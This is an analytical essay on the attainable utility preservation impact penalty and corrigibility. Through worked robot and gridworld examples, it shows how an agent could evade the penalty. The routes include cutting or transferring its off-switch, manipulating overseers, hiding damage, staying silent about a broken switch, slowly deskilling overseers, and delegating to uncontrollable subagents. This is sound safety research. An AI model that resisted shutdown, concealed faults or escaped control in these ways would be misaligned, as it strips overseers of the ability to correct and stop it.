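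The objection does hold when the robot has only a brief chance to disable the switch. Suppose the switch cabinet is open but someone is about to lock it. If the robot waits, it loses its chance, and the overseer can then stop 90% of its attempts to pursue the auxiliary goal. Disabling the switch now therefore incurs the full penalty of about 6.1. AUP protects the switch a good deal if the agent can reach it only once, but very little if it is always within reach.

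### Persuasion at the price of sabotage

Suppose the overseer smells smoke, suspects the robot and is 90% likely to press the switch. The robot could cut the cable, or it could talk the overseer out of pressing the switch. If persuasion succeeds completely, the robot stays on, and its attainable utility of 250 and penalty of 6.03 are the same as if it had cut the cable.

This is a strength of AUP up to a point, because AUP doesn't rely on a definition of deception that the robot could evade. It penalizes anything the robot says in proportion to how much the statement lowers the chance of a shutdown, whether the robot lies to people, flatters them or frightens them.

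But the same penalty applies if the robot tells the truth. Perhaps the smoke comes from a toaster in the staff kitchen, where the robot has a camera.

| What the robot does | Chance of a press afterwards | Weighted penalty | Principal's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.9 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Cut the cable | 0 | 6.03 | 0 bits |
| Manipulate the overseer into never pressing, whatever they want | 0 | 6.03 | 0 bits |
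| Show the overseer the toaster | 0 | 6.03 | 1 bit |

An overseer who has seen the toaster can still press the switch but no longer wants to, which is full control by Turner's measure. Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". AUP does not distinguish inappropriate influence from other influence. It discourages influence over the shutdown decision in general, and most strongly when the overseer is most likely to act.

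Some designers might accept a robot that never discusses its own shutdown, because it can't dishonestly talk anyone out of shutting it down, and an unnecessary shutdown usually does little harm. But the overseer then has to decide without information that only the robot has. That could be dangerous if, for example, the robot were running a cooling system and knew that stopping it would cause a fire.

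A more serious gap is that manipulation incurs no penalty if it leaves the chance of a shutdown unchanged. In Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, manipulation changes which users ask the chatbot to stop, but the share who ask is always half. If the chatbot acts before it knows which kind of user it has, its attainable utility is 125 with or without manipulation, so the penalty for manipulating everyone is zero.

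If the chatbot waited until it knew that a particular user was unhappy, it would face almost certain shutdown, and the penalty for changing that user's mind would be enormous. It incurs a smaller penalty by manipulating all users early. The users lose their vigilance, but Turner's measure doesn't fall here either, because a reversed request would still determine what the chatbot does.

### A stranger with the off-switch

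The overseer's press affects the robot's attainable utility only because it ends the robot's activity, so it makes no difference who presses the switch. If the robot gives the switch to a stranger who is equally likely to use it, the attainable utility stays at $250(1-p)$, and the penalty is zero for every $p$. But the principal's control falls from 1 bit to 0, and the stranger's rises from 0 to 1.

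The stranger will probably press the switch more or less often than the principal's overseer would. Suppose the overseer has a 10% chance of pressing it and the stranger a 20% chance. Giving the stranger the switch lowers attainable utility from 225 to 200, for a penalty of 0.074. Taking it back raises attainable utility from 200 to 225, for a penalty of 0.084. The agent is therefore penalized slightly more for returning control to its rightful holder than for taking it away, because the change in attainable utility is the same size but SCALE is smaller when the stranger, who presses more often, holds the switch.

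This may be due to the choice of auxiliary goal, since staying on has nothing to do with who holds the switch. The random goals in Turner and colleagues' experiments give every state its own reward. If the agent's model includes who holds the switch, almost every such goal gives different rewards depending on whether the principal or the stranger holds it, so handing it over usually incurs some penalty.

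However, random goals are just as likely to favour the stranger. To make this precise, pair every state $s$ with a mirror state $\varphi(s)$, which is identical except that the other person holds the switch. Let the action "transfer" move the switch from whoever has it to the other person. Suppose the warehouse works the same way on both sides, which means that for every action $a$

$$T(\varphi(s')\mid\varphi(s),a)=T(s'\mid s,a)$$

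For any auxiliary goal $R$, there is a mirrored goal $R^{\varphi}(s)=R(\varphi(s))$, which rewards each state as $R$ rewards its mirror image. An agent pursuing the mirrored goal in the original world is in the same position as one pursuing the original goal in the mirrored world, so

$$Q_{R^{\varphi}}(s,a)=Q_{R}(\varphi(s),a)$$

If the designer draws the reward of every state independently from the same distribution, a goal and its mirror image are equally likely to be on the list. It follows that

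$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,\text{transfer})}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{PENALTY}(\varphi(s),\text{transfer})}{\text{SCALE}(\varphi(s))}\right]$$

The left side is the expected penalty for taking the switch from the principal and giving it to the stranger, and the right side is the expected penalty for returning it. A particular list of goals may by chance favour the principal or the stranger, but it is no more likely to favour the principal, and drawing more goals doesn't change that.

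The penalty can also be tiny in both directions. Suppose the transfer is now or never, and that whoever holds the switch, a farsighted robot can bring about any of $k$ final arrangements of the warehouse. For a random goal, the best of $k$ arrangements has an average reward of $k/(k+1)$. The best arrangement on the principal's side and the best on the stranger's side differ by $2k/((k+1)(2k+1))$ on average. With a long list of goals, the weighted penalty for the transfer is therefore about

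$$\lambda\cdot\frac{2}{2k+1}$$

This is 0.45 if there is only one arrangement, 0.064 if there are ten and 0.0007 if there are a thousand. When there are many arrangements, nearly every goal has an excellent one whether or not the principal holds the switch. Losing all the states in which the principal holds it therefore barely affects what the robot can attain, and even an irreversible transfer incurs almost no penalty.

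The mirror condition is an idealization. A principal knows the business and a stranger doesn't, so the warehouse would run differently under each. But the penalties would depend on how each person affects the robot's abilities, as they did with the strict stranger. A person is the principal because they are entitled to instruct the robot. That entitlement depends on contracts and laws and need not affect what the robot can do.

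The stepwise baseline makes the problem worse once someone else has taken control from the principal. Suppose a thief takes the switch on Monday. On Tuesday the robot compares its actions with doing nothing that day, which would leave the switch with the thief. Leaving it there therefore incurs no penalty, while returning it counts as a change. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly to allow for the responses of other agents, such as people, but it allows for a thief's intervention in the same way as the principal's. Measuring from the starting state would lower the penalty for returning the switch, but that baseline also led agents to block the pallet.

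### A broken switch and a silent robot

So far, only the robot's own actions have reduced the principal's control. Now suppose the cable has corroded, but everyone still believes the switch works. The principal then has 0 bits of control over shutdown. Soares and colleagues' third requirement for a corrigible agent is that it repairs such a fault or at least reports it.

If the robot says nothing, it stays on, with an attainable utility of 250. If it reports the fault, suppose there is a 50% chance that the company decides to retire it by cutting its power at the mains. Its attainable utility is then 125, and the weighted penalty is

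$$0.67\cdot\frac{250-125}{250}=0.335$$

Silence is the no-op action, so its penalty is always zero. The robot would therefore report the fault only if its task reward for reporting exceeded 0.335.

Suppose the robot repairs the cable itself, and the overseer would then press the switch with probability $p$. The repair lowers the attainable utility from 250 to $250(1-p)$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda p$. For a 1% chance of a press, the penalty is about 0.007, the same as for disabling a working switch. The robot is again penalized about as much for restoring control as for removing it, and in this case it has no reason to do either unless its task gives it one.

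A shutdown after a report could be temporary. If there is a 50% chance that the company turns the robot off for ten steps to fix the cable, the penalty is only about 0.013. A designer could easily add a reward for reporting that outweighs this. But they would have to list broken switches in advance, along with every other fault the overseer would want to know about, and AUP was attractive partly because designers didn't need such a list.

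The same calculation applies whenever a robot informs its overseer of something or asks for permission. Suppose the robot wants to throw away some boxes that may or may not be rubbish, and doing so carries a penalty of 0.05 for lost options. If it asks first, there is a 20% chance that the question alarms the overseer, who then retires it. Asking therefore carries a penalty of 0.134, so the robot does better to throw the boxes away without asking. The overseer could remove this incentive by committing to answer the robot's questions and never switch it off because of what it tells them, but this would weaken their control in another way.

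Turner hoped in 2018 that if people promised to switch an agent off only after they saw it behave badly, an agent that wanted to leave its chance of shutdown unchanged would avoid bad behaviour. He also noted that the agent might still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. A simple calculation supports his concern. Suppose the fastest way to move a load dents a shelf, and an overseer who saw the dent would retire the robot half of the time. Denting the shelf openly incurs a penalty of 0.335. If the robot dents the shelf and turns the damaged side to the wall, it incurs no penalty for changing its chance of staying on.

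Turner listed concealment among the known ways to game the penalty. He proposed an extra rule forbidding any action that doesn't make the agent's own task more attainable than doing nothing would. This rule may not stop the robot from hiding the dent, since avoiding shutdown helps it finish its task. It also can't make the robot report the corroded cable, because it only restricts actions and staying silent isn't an action. It would forbid the report, since reporting doesn't help the robot with its task.

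Giving an agent the same goals as its principal doesn't fully solve the problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models shutdown when an AI knows things that the human doesn't, and shows that under optimal play, even an AI that assists a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. The human's lack of information is therefore a separate problem from the agent's desire to stay on. The design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reflects this by giving truthfulness and access to the switch their own objectives, apart from a penalty that extends AUP.

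### Overseers who lose the skill to oversee

A switch also fails if the overseer no longer knows when to press it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its operator gets, which leaves the operator poorly prepared to step in when it matters most.

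Mitchell and colleagues describe several ways users' control over AI agents can weaken. When an agent keeps asking its user to approve its next step, the user eventually stops paying close attention. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. People who delegate their work have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion, and people new to a task may never learn it well enough to judge the agent's work.

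Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is only indirectly about overseers, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study that measured the brain activity of people writing essays with a language model. The size of the effect on someone supervising an agent is therefore uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while the plan is still running. This difference is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it doesn't establish that people won't manage it.

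To see how AUP would score such a loss, suppose there is a 10% chance that the warehouse robot develops a serious fault. The overseer presses the switch only if they notice one. At first they notice 90% of faults, so the chance of a press is 9%. After a year of approving the robot's plans, they notice 30%, and the chance of a press is 3%. The chance of a fault that nobody stops has risen from 1% to 7%. If a single action caused all of this, its weighted penalty would be

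$$0.67\cdot\frac{250(0.97-0.91)}{250\cdot 0.91}\approx 0.044$$

The robot would accept that for any task worth more than 0.044. This figure assumes a year-long rollout and a world model that includes the overseer's skill. The nine-step rollouts in Turner and colleagues' experiments would end long before the overseer forgot anything.

Turner's measure again gives a mixed result. The overseer can still press the switch at will, so the switch still counts for 1 bit. But the measure includes only the policies the human can think of and carry out, so it falls from 3 bits to 1 for an overseer who could once have reprogrammed the robot in any of eight ways and can now only stop it or leave it running. The penalty would reflect this loss only if the reprogramming would have changed what the robot could attain.

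AUP would also discourage some of the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that agents ask questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a risky approval, and that developers plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether the overseer catches them. They also want people to do the underlying work regularly without AI. If the robot's questions brought the share of faults the overseer notices from 30% back up to 90%, the penalty would be about 0.041, nearly the same as for causing the decline.

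The task reward may also reinforce behaviour that weakens oversight. Developers often train and evaluate agents on whether users approve of what they do. Tired overseers approve quickly, so Mitchell and colleagues warn that training on their approvals could favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which make overseers less attentive. An agent that learned to produce these would earn reward for each easy approval and incur almost no penalty.

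### Losing control a little at a time

Deskilling involves no single high-impact act, and other losses of control can happen in the same way. Suppose the overseer is 90% likely to press the switch at the end of the month. In 100 equal steps, the robot makes itself so convenient that they won't press it, and each step comes with a useful piece of work worth 1. A single action with the same effect would incur a penalty of 6.03, more than most tasks would be worth. When the change is spread over 100 steps, the penalty is 0.06 for the first step and smaller for each later one. The total is about 1.6, because SCALE rises as shutdown becomes less likely. (With the one-step SCALE, the total is 0.6 however many steps the robot takes.) The robot receives 100 for its work, and the penalty for each step never comes close to the reward for that step's work.

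The penalty does add up in this example, so the robot doesn't escape it altogether by moving slowly. But moving slowly spreads the penalty for the loss of control over many small steps, and the reward from the work offsets it at each one. To prevent this, a designer would have to raise $\lambda$ to about 11, so that the penalty for the first step exceeds 1. In the original gridworlds, the penalty outweighed the reward for finishing the task at a $\lambda$ of 1.

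Turner himself has raised a wider version of this doubt. If people lose control of the future because the world as a whole gradually drifts off course, he writes, it isn't clear how limiting any single agent's impact would prevent it. A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a discussion on Turner's website, considers it wishful thinking to assume that people wouldn't let things go wrong gradually, since the same assumption would imply that wars and slow environmental disasters never happen. The contributor thinks low-impact AI would be most useful if people were able to build an AI that would transform the world quickly, had all decided not to, and were mainly worried about doing so by accident. They find this situation coherent but quite unlikely.

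Defenders of AUP can reply that Turner presents its aim as preventing catastrophes, not preserving every form of control. Neither keeping quiet about a corroded cable nor leaving an overseer slightly worse at spotting faults is a catastrophe. On Turner's account, if an agent hasn't gained much power over people, they can still notice what it is doing, dislike it and shut it off, so they can deal with lesser failures as they arise.

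This reply has some merit. Disabling a switch doesn't give the warehouse robot control of the city, and a good list of auxiliary goals would heavily penalise a later attempt to take over the power supply. Suppose the takeover tripled what the robot could attain for a typical goal. The penalty would be $0.67 \times 2 = 1.34$, whether or not the switch still worked. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe could therefore treat the switch as a second line of defence and accept some damage to it.

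But the reply relies on people being able to shut the agent off, which these cases put in doubt. The robot can cut the cable while a shutdown seems unlikely, hand the switch to someone else, or say nothing when the switch breaks. After that, only the penalty can keep the robot from causing a catastrophe. If the penalty has an error, such as a missing auxiliary goal, a rollout that ends too soon or a weight that is too low, the overseer can't correct the error by switching the robot off.

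## Why a penalty tied to one agent's abilities leaves gaps

A careful designer might correct settings faults such as a missing auxiliary goal, a short rollout and a low weight. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who began *Tackling the subagent problem* in 2016, raised an objection that better settings don't resolve, because it concerns the definition of attainable utility.

Attainable utility measures what one particular agent could achieve. With thirty auxiliary goals, the penalty is zero whenever all thirty pairs of attainable utilities match, which can happen even when the two worlds being compared are very different. Armstrong concludes in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". An agent that restricts itself,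 or leaves the work to another system, can hold its measured ability steady while its total influence grows.

### Two buttons and a second robot

Armstrong's example is a small grid with a blue button and a red button. The agent earns a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches the blue button. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when any robot first reaches the red button, which is eight steps from the agent's starting square. The attainable utility of that goal is therefore $\gamma^8$, or about 0.43 with $\gamma = 0.9$.

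Suppose the penalty counts only gains in ability, measured against a world in which the agent never acts. The agent then incurs a penalty whenever it comes within eight steps of the red button. The short route to the blue button passes that close, but a longer, 28-step route avoids the penalty.

The agent can also assemble a second robot, which reaches the blue button by the short route in nine steps. On the way, it passes one step from the red button:

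| Robot | Steps to the red button | Attainable utility if this robot pursued the red button |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, still at its starting square | 8 | 0.43 |
| The second robot | 1 | 0.9 |

The penalty depends only on the top row and stays at zero. If the agent can build the second robot in fewer than 19 steps without incurring a penalty, it earns its reward sooner than by walking. The inequality that limits an AUP agent's power still holds, since the agent's own power hasn't grown, but the inequality doesn't cover the power of anything the agent has built.

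This works only if the agent gives up control of the second robot. If the agent could shout "go south" and the robot obeyed, it could have the red button pressed in one step. Its own attainable utility would rise to 0.9, and it would incur a penalty for the increase. A penalty on gains therefore favours delegating to systems that the agent can't control. This is especially bad for a principal, because telling the agent to stop the other system would achieve nothing.

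Armstrong thinks that adding the second robot's abilities to the penalty would require a general definition of a subagent, which nobody has. The agent could replace the robot with something that makes no decisions, such as a boulder rolling past the red button, and it makes little sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. Even without a second object, if the agent could lock its own steering so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever becoming more able to press it.

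### Which penalties survive

The objection affects some penalties more than others. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, use Armstrong's word "indexical" for measures such as AUP and relative reachability, which depend on what the agent itself can attain. A non-indexical measure looks at the world directly. One proposal, nicknamed "twenty billion questions", would track a huge number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize the agent if they departed from the baseline. Armstrong's results for three kinds of penalty are:

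| What the penalty counts | With the stepwise inaction baseline | With the inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to facts about the world | Fails | Holds |
| Losses of the agent's ability | Fails | Holds |
| Gains in the agent's ability | Fails | Mostly fails |

The stepwise baseline fails in every row for the same reason. Once another system is doing the work, the agent only has to do nothing. Its action then matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero at every later step, whatever the other system does. Even twenty billion questions don't protect against this, because the baseline world also contains the other system.

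The inaction baseline keeps some restrictions in force, since it compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. In the button grid, the second robot can't press the red button without causing a penalty. As the robot approached the button, the agent's attainable utility would rise, because the agent could collect the auxiliary reward by waiting. But this restriction is weaker than the original, because it limits what the other system does rather than what the agent could do. Suppose one auxiliary goal rewards opening the warehouse safe. The penalty might stop a subagent from opening the safe, but it wouldn't stop the subagent from learning the combination and keeping it to itself. A principal has reason to care about this, because a system that can override people at any time already has power over them.

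Penalties on lost ability work better. In another version of the grid, the second robot has no legs, so the agent must give up its own. The agent starts 15 steps from the red button, and without legs its attainable utility falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to zero, which incurs a penalty. The agent can avoid this loss only if the second robot still obeys its orders and would press the red button whenever the agent wanted. In that case, the second robot extends the agent's abilities, and the agent can still call it back.

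A subagent can undermine AUP's penalty on gains, but the penalty on losses survives, which surprised Armstrong. Unfortunately, the penalty on gains is the more useful of the two for keeping a principal in control, because it gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown. In the Correction gridworld, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, since escaping shutdown is a gain. Naiff and Goel add that a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep its goals within reach, so failing to limit gains also weakens the limit on losses.

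Full AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in the agent's measured ability to achieve every goal on the list, which makes evasion harder. Armstrong compares this to someone who wants to carry little cash without losing access to money, and so spends the cash but keeps a bank card. He thinks an intelligent agent could probably satisfy all the conditions at once, because he found ways to do so himself in simple cases. This is an argument from plausibility, based on grids he worked out by hand, and he admitted that the step most open to criticism is whether an agent could build a subagent without incurring a penalty along the way.

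### The penalty for building a subagent

Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, argued that point in the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in Armstrong's series. A subagent's behaviour is a delayed effect of building it, and AUP uses rollouts to catch such effects. Only the rollout that begins with building the subagent includes what it achieves.

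Krakovna argued that the only subagents an agent can build without penalty are therefore those that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, and that designers can choose the goals to prevent this. For example, one goal could reward reaching any state except the one that existed before the agent started building the subagent. If nothing else changes, the world leaves that state only if the agent builds the subagent, so building it incurs a penalty.

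In his comments on the same post, Armstrong answered that choosing such a goal required a general way to identify subagents, which he suspects is impossible. Krakovna replied that the designer only has to identify the starting state, and she seems to be right. Armstrong's other, stronger answer was that showing that a subagent incurs some penalty isn't enough, because the agent will compare that penalty with the penalties for its other options. Doing nothing forever would always incur a smaller penalty, but designers want the agent to do something, so they set the penalty's weight low enough that it will.

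Suppose a task is worth 1. Before weighting, a careful way of doing it incurs a total penalty of 0.6, and delegating it to a subagent incurs 0.2. The agent's return for each value of $\lambda$ is then:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Do nothing | Do the task carefully | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.6 | −0.2 |

No penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the careful plan. If the designers started with a high $\lambda$ and lowered it until the agent did something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest, its first useful action would be to delegate.

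It is uncertain whether real penalties would fall in this order, but Armstrong gave a reason to expect it. A subagent can adjust its effects on the auxiliary goals far more finely than an ordinary action can. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave another reason. An agent driving along a winding road has to keep turning the wheel, and the stepwise baseline with rollouts penalizes each turn because its outcome differs greatly from the crash that doing nothing would cause. If the agent builds a subagent to drive instead, a single comparison at the time of building replaces these repeated penalties. Krakovna considered this a general fault in rollouts that needs fixing.

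### Turner's revised penalty

Turner also came to think that a very capable agent could game the auxiliary goals. Suppose the only such goal is staying on. An agent might become far better at its real task, and gain a lot of power over people, while its measured ability to stay on remained the same. In 2020 he revised the penalty in four steps:

1. **Use the agent's own goal.** Agents usually gain power to pursue their own goals, so Turner made the task reward $R$ the only auxiliary goal. The agent can't become better at pursuing $R$ without the penalty's measure of that ability rising too.
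2. **Ignore immediate reward.** The Q-value of an action includes the reward for the current step, so the agent would incur a penalty just for doing its job. Turner compares only what the agent can attain from the next state onward.
3. **Rescale.** The original formula divides by what the agent can attain after doing nothing. This number grows with the agent's power, which makes the penalty smaller. Turner divides by how much the agent would lose by wasting one step.
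4. **Penalize only increases.** The agent already has a reason to preserve its ability to pursue its own goal, and many mild plans use up some of that ability.

The result is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\cdot\frac{\max\big(F(s,a)-F(s,\varnothing),\,0\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $F(s,a)$ is the average of $V^*_R$ over the states that may follow action $a$. If the denominator is zero, doing nothing is already the best action, and the agent does nothing.

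This agent maximizes $R_{\text{AUP}}$, however, while the penalty measures its ability to earn $R$. Turner connects the two with an inequality:

$$V^*_R(s)\;\geq\;V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}(s)$$

Keeping the agent's ability to earn $R$ low also limits its ability to earn $R_{\text{AUP}}$, because the penalty is never negative. Any policy earns at least as much $R$ as $R_{\text{AUP}}$, so the maximum achievable $R$ is at least the maximum achievable $R_{\text{AUP}}$.

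But the inequality only makes $V^*_R$ an upper limit on $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$. If $V^*_R$ is 100 and $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ is 20, $V^*_{R_{\text{AUP}}}$ can rise to 80 while $V^*_R$ stays at 100. Turner noted this and didn't consider it a serious problem. It still allows for Armstrong's objection, though, because an agent that frees itself from future penalties increases the reward it can get after penalties without becoming any better at the task.

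In Correction, the revised agent resists shutdown only when $\lambda$ is at most 0.125, but much of this improvement comes from the rescaling, which also penalizes harmless progress.

Two cases with $\gamma = 0.996$ show how. In the first, the agent crosses an empty square and can then press a button for a single reward of 1. In the second, it pulls a lever that gives it a reward of 1 on every later step, worth 250 in total. Crossing the square raises what the agent can attain by 0.004, and pulling the lever raises it by 1. Wasting a step instead would lose the agent about 0.004 in the first case and about 1 in the second. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the gain divided by this loss, which comes to $1.004\lambda$ in both cases. A step that greatly increases the agent's power can therefore incur the same penalty as a step across the floor.

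The revised penalty can still favour harmless work if that work lies off the fastest route to the highest reward. An agent that ignored the lever and did small jobs for immediate reward would incur no penalty. Turner's guarantee for lowering $\lambda$ safely requires catastrophic plans to incur a much larger penalty, perhaps ten times that of the most impactful plan designers would accept. Nobody has shown that this holds in realistic tasks.

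Krakovna objected to the revision on other grounds. The agent's own reward usually doesn't match what people want, or they wouldn't need an impact measure, whereas random goals may happen to cover things people value. She imagined an AI rewarded for designing new viruses in a laboratory. The revised penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks, which make it better at the job, but not from letting a virus escape. Turner agreed that the revision isn't suited to preventing ordinary side effects. He had designed it for superintelligent agents, whose main danger he took to be power-seeking. That defence depends on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which Krakovna doubted because a pandemic could kill most people without anyone seizing power.

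### The objection that remains

The revised penalty is still zero when the agent does nothing. Armstrong pointed out to Turner that, once it had built a subagent, the agent could therefore still avoid all later penalties by doing nothing. He also argued that the agent could arrange the building work so that, at each step, continuing and pausing left the agent equally able to pursue $R$. Building the subagent would then incur no penalty either.

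Even if the penalty uses the agent's own goal, the agent can still have a reason to build a subagent that holds the agent's abilities constant. As a reader replied to Turner, the subagent can do the task itself, and if the reward arrives whoever does the work, the agent loses no reward by becoming helpless. Turner had hoped that using the agent's own goal would remove the motive, because such a subagent would also prevent the agent from getting better at its task.

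Armstrong later made the more general point that an agent can undermine AUP if it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. Turner wrote that he "basically" agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive to do this. He first argued that the problem was probably fixable, because earlier objections to AUP had been. Armstrong replied that all earlier impact measures had turned out to be breakable, so AUP probably was too. Turner later thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, and said that nobody should put the revised formula into a highly capable AI.

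### When the principal can stop only the first agent

This gap most directly affects Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement, that any new agents must stay correctable. Suppose the warehouse robot, whose only auxiliary goal is staying on, starts a second machine that does the same work and has no off-switch. If the chance that somebody presses the robot's own switch stays at 10%, the robot's attainable utility is 225 with or without the machine, so the penalty is zero. The principal can still stop the robot, and therefore still has 1 bit of control by Turner's measure, which considers only the original AI's later policy. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition handles this case better because it requires every subagent to stop as well.

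An agent that accepts its own shutdown may still build other agents that nobody can stop. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models a car factory in which the main agent can build a second assembly line. One design for the agent was indifferent to whether anyone could stop the new line's controller. An extra term in the agent's utility function removed this indifference but also gave the agent a weak incentive to lobby.

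Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, observes that a correctable agent has little value if it replaces itself with a more capable one that isn't correctable. Hudson's method rewards an agent as though it had refused every update to its goal, and adds a small bonus for accepting, so that it gains nothing by refusing. An extension adds a large penalty for creating new agents that lack the same property. The proof assumes a known list of actions that create such agents. For the near term, Hudson suggests that the list could include training a neural network on an uncorrectable goal, but leaves a full definition to later work. The experiments test only the basic method, in which the agent accepts updates to itself.

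AUP was supposed to make it unnecessary to list the machines an agent must not build, and such a list would be incomplete anyway. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent doesn't need to build anything if it can persuade a person to act for it. AUP treats a person who does the agent's work the same way it treats a machine that does it, as part of the environment.

A designer could instead penalize the agent whenever anyone or anything becomes better at an auxiliary goal. This would discourage the agent from creating powerful subagents, but it would also give the agent a reason to keep people from becoming more capable. To avoid this, the penalty would have to treat people differently from machines.

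## Where assumptions about humans enter the penalty

A penalty that treated people differently from machines would contain an explicit human model, but information about people can also enter a penalty whose formula has no term for them. To calculate the AUP penalty, an agent needs a forecast of what will happen if it does nothing, a description of the world's possible states, and a list of auxiliary goals. In a gridworld, the first two come with the environment, and the goals can be generated randomly. Outside a gridworld, designers have to get all three from other sources.

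### Forecasting a shutdown

In the Correction gridworld, the agents that left the off-switch alone could foresee the shutdown because their model included the timer that triggered it. If a person decides whether to shut the agent down, the agent has to predict that decision.

The choice of baseline also rests on an assumption about who looks after the agent's surroundings. Turner and colleagues explain that the starting-state baseline assumes the world was already set up well for the correct goal when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will set it up well, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that such processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that has spilled paint incurs no further penalty for leaving it on the floor, which makes sense only if someone else will clean it up.

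A designer who wanted to avoid modelling the overseer could give the agent only the probability of a shutdown at each time step, and nothing about who causes it or why. This bare event model is enough for scheduled shutdowns. If a warehouse turns its robots off at six every evening, a robot needs only the timetable. Correction tests a case of this kind.

Unscheduled shutdowns are harder to forecast, and the forecast is worst in the kind of emergency that the off-switch is for. Suppose the overseer has shut the warehouse robot down on 10 of its last 1,000 shifts, so the event model predicts a 1% chance of shutdown on every shift. If staying on is the only auxiliary goal, cutting the cable to the off-switch incurs a weighted penalty of about 0.007. If the overseer smells smoke one day and is 90% likely to press the switch, an accurate forecast would make the penalty 6.03, but the event model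 still makes it about 0.007.

Designers could improve the event model in two ways without predicting anyone's behavior. They could add a warning light that the overseer turns on before pressing the switch. The model would then need only the rule that a shutdown follows the light. Cutting the cable while the light was on would incur a very large penalty, but locking the overseer out of the control room before they reached the light would still incur only a tiny penalty. Designers could instead fix the chance of a shutdown at 50% in the penalty's forecast, whatever the true chance. Cutting the cable would then always incur a penalty of 0.67.

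Neither change covers persuasion. A bare event model can protect the switch and the cable, but nothing the robot tells the overseer can change the modelled chance of a shutdown, so the robot incurs no penalty for talking the overseer out of pressing the switch. If designers let that chance depend on what the robot says, the event model becomes a model of how the overseer reacts.

This gap would matter less if the robot also planned with the bare model, because it then couldn't predict that persuasion would work. A robot built on a language model could predict this and make plans that rely on persuasion, an effect the penalty leaves out.

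Turner hoped the threat of shutdown would give the agent an incentive to behave well. A bare event model would also remove that incentive, because the incentive depends on the agent's forecast of what people will notice and dislike.

### Deciding which states are different

The random goals in the gridworlds assign a reward to every state, so somebody has to decide what counts as a separate state. In Turner and colleagues' grids, states differ in the positions of things such as a crate, a vase or a person. A real room also contains heat and air currents. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, observed in response to Kumar and Garrabrant that supposedly human-independent measures of side effects generally group many physical states together, and that people choose the groups according to what they value. Krakovna made a similar objection to AUP, arguing that most random goals in the real world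 would reward particular configurations of air molecules.

A small calculation shows why this would be a problem. Suppose a farsighted agent can leave a vase whole or broken, and can also leave the air in any of $m$ configurations. A random goal gives each of the $2m$ combinations a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent breaks the vase, only $m$ combinations remain. On average, the best available reward falls from $2m/(2m+1)$ to $m/(m+1)$. With a long list of goals, the weighted penalty is therefore about

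$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2(m+1)}$$

With $\lambda = 0.67$, this is 0.168 if the description ignores the air ($m=1$), 0.030 if it includes ten air configurations and 0.0003 if it includes a thousand. Opening a window that puts half of the air configurations out of reach gets the same penalty as breaking the vase. To make the vase matter more than the air, designers have to leave the air out of the description or choose goals that involve vases.

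They could also limit what the agent perceives. If it can't detect air molecules, states that differ only in the positions of those molecules look the same to it. But Krakovna points out that some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. A camera would miss the gas as well as harmless air currents. She thinks filtering out irrelevant details automatically would be difficult, and that a useful impact measure that is truly independent of values may be impossible.

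Turner replied that this misunderstands AUP, which in his view isn't about the state of the world. The gridworld goals refer to states only because the agent can observe the whole state. In a larger world, he would define goals over the agent's observations. An action would then have a high impact if it greatly changed the agent's ability to bring about the observations a goal rewards. Losing its power supply would reduce that ability for almost any goal, however arbitrary. On this view, the penalty works because power is useful for most goals, so their content hardly matters.

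He also asked whether the objection applies to an agent whose only auxiliary goal is staying on. Krakovna agreed that it doesn't, because that goal isn't random. This answers the objection about air molecules, but the survival goal doesn't protect a vase unless breaking it affects the agent's chance of staying on. The penalty also now depends mainly on a forecast of whether someone will turn the agent off, and that forecast is the hardest part of the penalty to design without modelling the overseer.

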